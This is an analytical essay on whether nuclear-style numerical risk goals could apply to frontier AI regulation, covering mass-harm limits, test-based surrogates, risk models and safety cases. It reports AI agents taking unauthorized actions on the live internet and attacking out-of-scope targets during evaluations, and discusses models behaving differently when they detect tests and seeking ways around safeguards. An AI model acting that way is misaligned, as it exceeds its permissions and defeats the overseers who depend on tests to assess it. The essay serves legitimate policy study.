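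Suppose a regulator applied the NRC's fraction, 0.1% of the background risk of accidental death, to AI. The American background risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal would be 5 in 10 million per person per year. If the regulator used this figure for all 8 billion people in the world, AI could cause an average of 4,000 deaths a year and still meet the goal.

Those deaths might be scattered, from causes such as bad medical advice and crashes. Or AI might usually kill nobody but have a 5 in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. Over a century, the scattered deaths would total 400,000, while in the second case AI would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone. A regulator with only the individual goal would have to accept both, so it needs a separate limit on mass harm, as Britain has for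 nuclear sites.

Existing practice gives little help in choosing that limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, but that limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The table extends four rules to an event that kills everyone, which is far beyond anything they were written to cover.

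| Rule | Implied limit on the yearly chance of killing 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of background accident risk | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, with the ACRS's 1980 exponent of 1.2 for large accidents | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| British policy on radioactive waste | Far below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Dutch nuclear rule, which cuts the allowed frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

The British figure comes from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which starts from a policy that caps the annual risk to about five people at 1 in a million. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a global catastrophe gives an annual limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, but the paper argues that the limit should be much lower.

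The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, so someone would have to choose one. Nobody could show that an AI system met any but the loosest limits, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis is much greater than 1 in 200 million. A qualitative duty to prevent such an event, with several independent safeguards, would be easier to enforce.

The regulator would also have to divide the allowance among AI models, because many of them can affect the same person. The NRC can apply its objectives to each plant because few people live near several. If 20 AI models each used the whole allowance, the total risk to a person affected by all of them would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

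### A surrogate measured in tests

Core damage frequency is useful because engineers can estimate how often a damaged core would kill people nearby. A possible counterpart for AI is the rate at which models take unauthorized actions in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published such a rate after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that AI agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI found no resulting harm.

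Suppose companies give such agents 100,000 similar tasks a year, and the agents act without authorization in 8% of them. The expected number of serious harms a year is 8,000 times the chance that an unauthorized action leads to serious harm. If that chance is 1 in a million, we would expect one serious harm every 125 years. If it is 1 in 1,000, we would expect eight a year. We can't tell from AISI's result which chance is closer to the truth. Even if the ten runs were independent, finding no harm in them would be consistent with a chance as high as 26%.

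The 8% figure is not stable either. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It said it could not yet judge how likely such behavior was in other settings.

The chance of harm can change too. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. If a more capable model acted without authorization half as often, but each attempt were ten times as likely to succeed, the test result would improve while the expected harm rose fivefold.

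Reactor risk models often rank designs correctly even when their totals are wrong, but tests of AI models can produce conflicting rankings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol in simulated security tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Both results may be right for their own settings, so a regulator using one as a surrogate would have to know which setting resembled real use.

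Some developers already use test scores as triggers without showing how the scores relate to harm. Stelling and colleagues praise one company for setting clear numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control, but they found no explanation of why its two tests, one internal and one public, indicate those risks. The NRC's staff at least derived their limit on large early releases from a detailed study of a real plant.

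### Risk models

An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so the closest equivalent to a reactor PRA is a misuse risk model, which divides an attack into steps and estimates how much AI would help with each.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of this sort assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice with AI help completes each in 10% of attempts. If the steps are independent, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If every step depends on the same skill, the rate could be as high as 1 in 10. Reactor analysts faced the same problem when a single fault could disable several backup pumps.

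The data are also poor. Test scores are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident databases often omit what part AI played. As more attackers adopt AI, it will also get harder to estimate what they could have done without it, which is the baseline for measuring AI's contribution.

Building a risk model can still be useful before anyone trusts its total risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that building one exposes assumptions and missing evidence, and shows which steps are bottlenecks for an attacker. WASH-1400 was similarly useful because it drew attention to small leaks and human error.

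### Rules, decisions, records and reviewers

Engineers had detailed requirements for reactors long before they could estimate the risk of an accident, but AI developers have far fewer such requirements. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive safety requirements. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models existed. In October 2026, AISI published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them.

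The July incident suggests some precautions that rules could require. AISI now says that evaluation designers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, much as a reactor designer assumes a broken pipe, and should limit in advance what it could do. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that the model can solve the task in the intended way. OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. An inspector could check for all of these precautions, including explicit instructions on internet use, without knowing how often models misbehave.

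AI developers make decisions under their own safety frameworks, so each developer judges its own models. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out what a reactor owner should prove and gives the NRC's staff grounds for refusal. With a similar guide, an AI regulator could check whether a new model meets the rules, keeps independent safeguards and adequate margins, adds little risk, and will be monitored after release. The added risk would be the hardest to judge, because the NRC has an estimate of a reactor's total risk to compare it with, and nobody has one for AI. Without that estimate, an AI regulator could approve a long series of models, each only slightly riskier than the one before.

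Reactor analysts can pool failure reports from many plants. Jackson and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. For regulators to calculate an incident rate, developers would also have to report how many comparable tasks their systems performed. AISI's report is unusually useful because it gives the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved.

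The NRC can refuse a license, and the ACRS can criticize both the applicant and the NRC. AISI can test models before release but cannot block their release. Reviewers also make mistakes. In the July incident, AISI gave the agents internet access without monitoring designed to catch this behavior as it happened. AISI intends to have METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

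### Adversaries and test-aware models

The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An AI regulator could not leave out deliberate misuse so easily, because the threat from criminals and hostile governments is among the main reasons for having a goal. Like the NRC, it could still require protection against attackers without estimating how often they would attack.

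Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because there are many to study. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse, and calibrates a model of cyber risk with data from past incidents and from tests on simulated networks. It finds the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number. Even for cyberattacks, past frequencies may be misleading, because attackers look for routes that the latest safeguards do not cover. Like the individual goal, a threshold based on expected harm needs a separate limit on mass harm.

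Some AI models, unlike pumps, may behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security reports that AISI considered this the main limitation of its results for Astra. A clean record in 100 tests puts the true rate of misbehavior below about 3% only if the tests represent ordinary use. If the model recognized 90 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other ten are informative, and the evaluator may not know which ten they are. The true rate could then be as high as 26%.

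An AI agent can also look for ways around its safeguards, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that it can discover new ways to fail. An event tree with fixed branches represents this behavior poorly, so a developer needs barriers that work against actions nobody predicted.

### Estimates that go out of date

A reactor design stays in use for decades, so a careful risk study remains relevant for years, but AI risk estimates can become outdated within months. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

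The test did not reproduce a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI's forecast was for this test, not for real companies, and it was wrong within the year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

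Approvals based on such estimates should therefore expire after a fixed time, or sooner if a new model or tool exceeds what the estimate assumed. Expiry would work better for a model that the developer runs on its own computers than for one that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Does the nuclear comparison help?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, examines work that compares AI with nuclear technology, including proposals modeled on the NRC and on nuclear liability law. It also lists reasons AI is harder to regulate than nuclear technology: its workings are opaque, technology companies control it, and its safety goals may be ambiguous.

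*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their risks are below set thresholds, and presents nuclear power as an example to follow. It says the NRC requires reactor designers to show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* makes a similar claim about core meltdowns. But the NRC uses this figure as a benchmark, and the Commission refused to make it a requirement. An AI regulator that followed these descriptions would make approval depend on a calculated probability, which the NRC declined to do even for reactors, where the data are much better than for AI.

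The case for placing the burden of proof on developers is much stronger. An AI law could require a positive finding of safety before release, as the Atomic Energy Act does before a reactor may run, without setting a numerical threshold.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military systems, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering but not its standards. In their account, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then use a safety case to show that a system meets that threshold. AI developers instead set their own thresholds, and Google DeepMind's framework reverses the order by using a safety case to help set a target. An official who sees the term "safety case" may assume that the system has met an established standard when none exists.

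This is a good criticism of developers judging their own work, but the nuclear thresholds were set less democratically than Khlaaf and West suggest. Engineers and industry groups proposed most of the numbers, and a panel at an NRC workshop called the criteria behind them largely arbitrary. But the NRC did take public comment, and the officials who made the decision did not own reactors. Khlaaf and West also treat concerns about AI autonomy as speculative. AISI's July incident makes that view harder to defend, because agents acted against real people without instructions to do so.

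Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases could suit AI if developers used them properly, building the argument throughout design, training, release and retirement. Many current proposals focus on showing, just before release, that tests found no dangerous behavior. Aircraft engineers would not accept that, because they rely on careful decisions throughout the design as well as crash-free test flights.

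Jackson and colleagues reply that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihoods. They see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases, so a regulator could use both. Britain already uses both for nuclear sites, but it also has a regulator that can reject an inadequate safety case.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British ALARP duty as a way to handle a catastrophe whose severity appears infinite. But if it really is infinite, no precaution's cost can be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so the duty sets no limit on precautions. A finite calculation at $9 million per life would value 8 billion lives at $72 quadrillion. Reducing the yearly chance of losing them by 1 in a billion would be worth $72 million a year, or $720 million with a disproportion factor of ten. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so the regulator would still have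 to judge which precautions are reasonable.

### What could start now, and what must wait

A legislature could already require developers to justify their safety claims to an independent body that can refuse approval. It could adopt a qualitative goal for individual risk and another for mass harm. It could also publish a number for individual risk, as long as officials used it as an aim and did not claim to know whether a particular model met it.

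The regulator could write rules on containment, monitoring and access, and require several safeguards that do not all fail for the same reason. It could make developers report incidents along with how much their models are used, explain how each test score relates to harm, and repeat their analysis when a model changes substantially. These measures would take time and money, and some rules would prove unnecessary. The regulator could correct those rules later, but incident data that nobody had collected would be lost.

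Regulators should wait before setting numerical limits that decide whether a company may release a model. They would first need evidence that independent teams get similar estimates for the same system, that a surrogate measure continues to predict harm from one generation of models to the next, and that models behave in tests as they do in use. Cyber risk is the best place to look for this evidence, because incidents are frequent enough to check forecasts against them.

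Regulators should also wait before letting a developer remove a safeguard on the grounds that it adds little to estimated safety. The NRC published its general guide to such changes in 1998, 23 years after the first full reactor risk study, and the guide still requires defense in depth and monitoring. AI regulators may not need 23 years, but they would need a record of developers' pre-release estimates that outsiders later compared with what happened.
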